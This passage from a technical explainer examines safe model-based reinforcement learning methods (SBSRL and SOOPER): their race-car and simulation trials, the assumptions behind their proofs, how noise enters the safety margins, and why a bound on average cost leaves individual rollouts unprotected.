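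Gaussian processes become too slow for larger robots, so a second version of SBSRL replaces them with five neural networks. The researchers compared this version with SOOPER and with MBPO, which learns a similar model but has no safeguards, on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a quadruped. They ran each method 25 times per task, from five different starting points. MBPO exceeded the cost limit on some tasks. SBSRL stayed within the limit on all five and earned more reward than the safe baselines. Four people worked on both SOOPER and SBSRL, so careless tuning is less likely to explain SOOPER's lower reward.

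The hardware test used the same race car and tyres as SOOPER's. The researchers set the cost budget at 15 to allow light contact with the tyres but not hard collisions. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 time steps of driving data. The car then learned for 75 episodes, and the researchers repeated this three times. Its reward rose above that of the starting policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. A version that used only the average of the five networks' cost predictions had higher costs during training.

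The average over three runs can stay within the budget even if one run far exceeds it. For example, costs of 0, 0 and 40 would average 13.3, under the budget of 15. The safe record also begins after the initial data collection, so it depends on someone already having a safe way to drive the car.

### What the proofs assume about the robot and its noise

Both proofs describe the robot's motion by

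$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+w_t,$$

where $f$ is the unknown part that the robot can learn and $w_t$ is random noise. They assume the following:

- The noise is Gaussian, has a mean of zero and is independent at every time step.
- The function $f$ is smooth, and someone knows an upper bound $B$ on its complexity. This is the same kind of bound (an RKHS norm) that Fiedler and colleagues found nobody could derive for SafeOpt. In SBSRL it applies to the error of the initial model.
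- At least one policy is safe under every model that the initial knowledge allows.
- For SOOPER, the dynamics, rewards and costs change gradually, with known Lipschitz constants.

To reach the best safe policy, SOOPER also needs a prior policy whose cost from every state is no higher than that of the best safe policy. Otherwise, SOOPER converges to the best policy that its prior makes safely reachable.

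Collisions conflict with the assumption of known Lipschitz constants, as they did in safe CMA-ES, because the race car's cost jumps from zero to the car's full kinetic energy when it hits a tyre. The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful for a real machine, because a gust of wind or a camera delay affects many time steps in a row. SBSRL's race car received its five most recent measurements as input, which helps the model account for delays.

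Noise enters the safety margins in an unexpected way. In SBSRL, the margin is

$$\Delta=\zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{n}\,T^2\,c_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\zeta$ is the distance between the real dynamics and the closest sampled model, $n$ the number of state variables, $T$ the number of time steps, $c_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. SOOPER's charge for uncertainty likewise has the noise in its denominator. Less noise therefore means a larger margin. When noise is large, two slightly different models predict almost the same spread of next states, so mistaking one for the other changes the expected cost very little. When noise is small, the proof has to allow for the full effect of a small error.

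Noise in a robot makes the model harder to learn and widens the gap between an average rollout and a bad one, so it doesn't make the robot safer.

The formula also requires far more sampled models than the experiments used. Suppose a robot has seven state variables, like the race car, a rollout has 100 steps, the highest cost per step is 1, the noise is 0.1 and the safest known policy is 5 below the budget. One sampled model would then have to match the real dynamics to within about 0.00002 everywhere. With $B=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, drawing such a model would take at least 3.6 million samples, and probably far more. The experiments used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. The researchers describe the neural version as a heuristic that doesn't inherit the theorems. SOOPER's experiments also used neural networks, with the disagreement between them replacing the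 calibrated uncertainty that its proof requires.

The evidence for safety on the race car comes from the trials themselves. Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER in simulation with noise that broke their assumptions. They added a random error of up to 0.25 to each action, on a scale from −1 to 1, although the prior policies had trained without it. Average costs stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and performance didn't drop.

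### Why a single rollout can still go wrong

Both guarantees bound a policy's average cost by the budget, but not the cost of each rollout. The high probability in the theorems is the chance that this bound on the average holds throughout learning.

SOOPER responds to bad luck within a rollout because it counts the cost so far. Suppose the budget is 10, the car has already used 8, and the prior policy would finish the rollout at no further cost 99 times in 100 but crash at a cost of 100 the other time. The expected further cost is 1, which brings the expected total to 9. This is within the budget, so SOOPER lets the learner continue if the model is certain enough, but a crash under the prior policy would bring the rollout's actual cost to 108. Counting past costs helps most when harm builds up gradually, and less in a collision, where nearly all the cost arrives at once and the total beforehand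 may be zero.

SOOPER's proof also discounts later costs. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 60 steps a second, a crash five seconds into a rollout counts for 5% of its full cost. The experiments reported costs without this discount, and SBSRL's proof doesn't use one.

Both groups of researchers leave limits on individual states, rather than on total cost, to future work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) starts from per-state limits and describes expected-cost methods as unsuitable where safety is critical. It combines a learned Gaussian process model with a backup policy prepared in advance, and proves that the robot stays safe with high probability if the model is well calibrated.

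*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the budget but turns what remains into a cost limit for each action. For instance, with 6 left and 30 steps to go, an even split would allow 0.2 per step. Such a limit would stop a robot from using its whole budget on one hard collision, provided the robot can predict the collision before acting.
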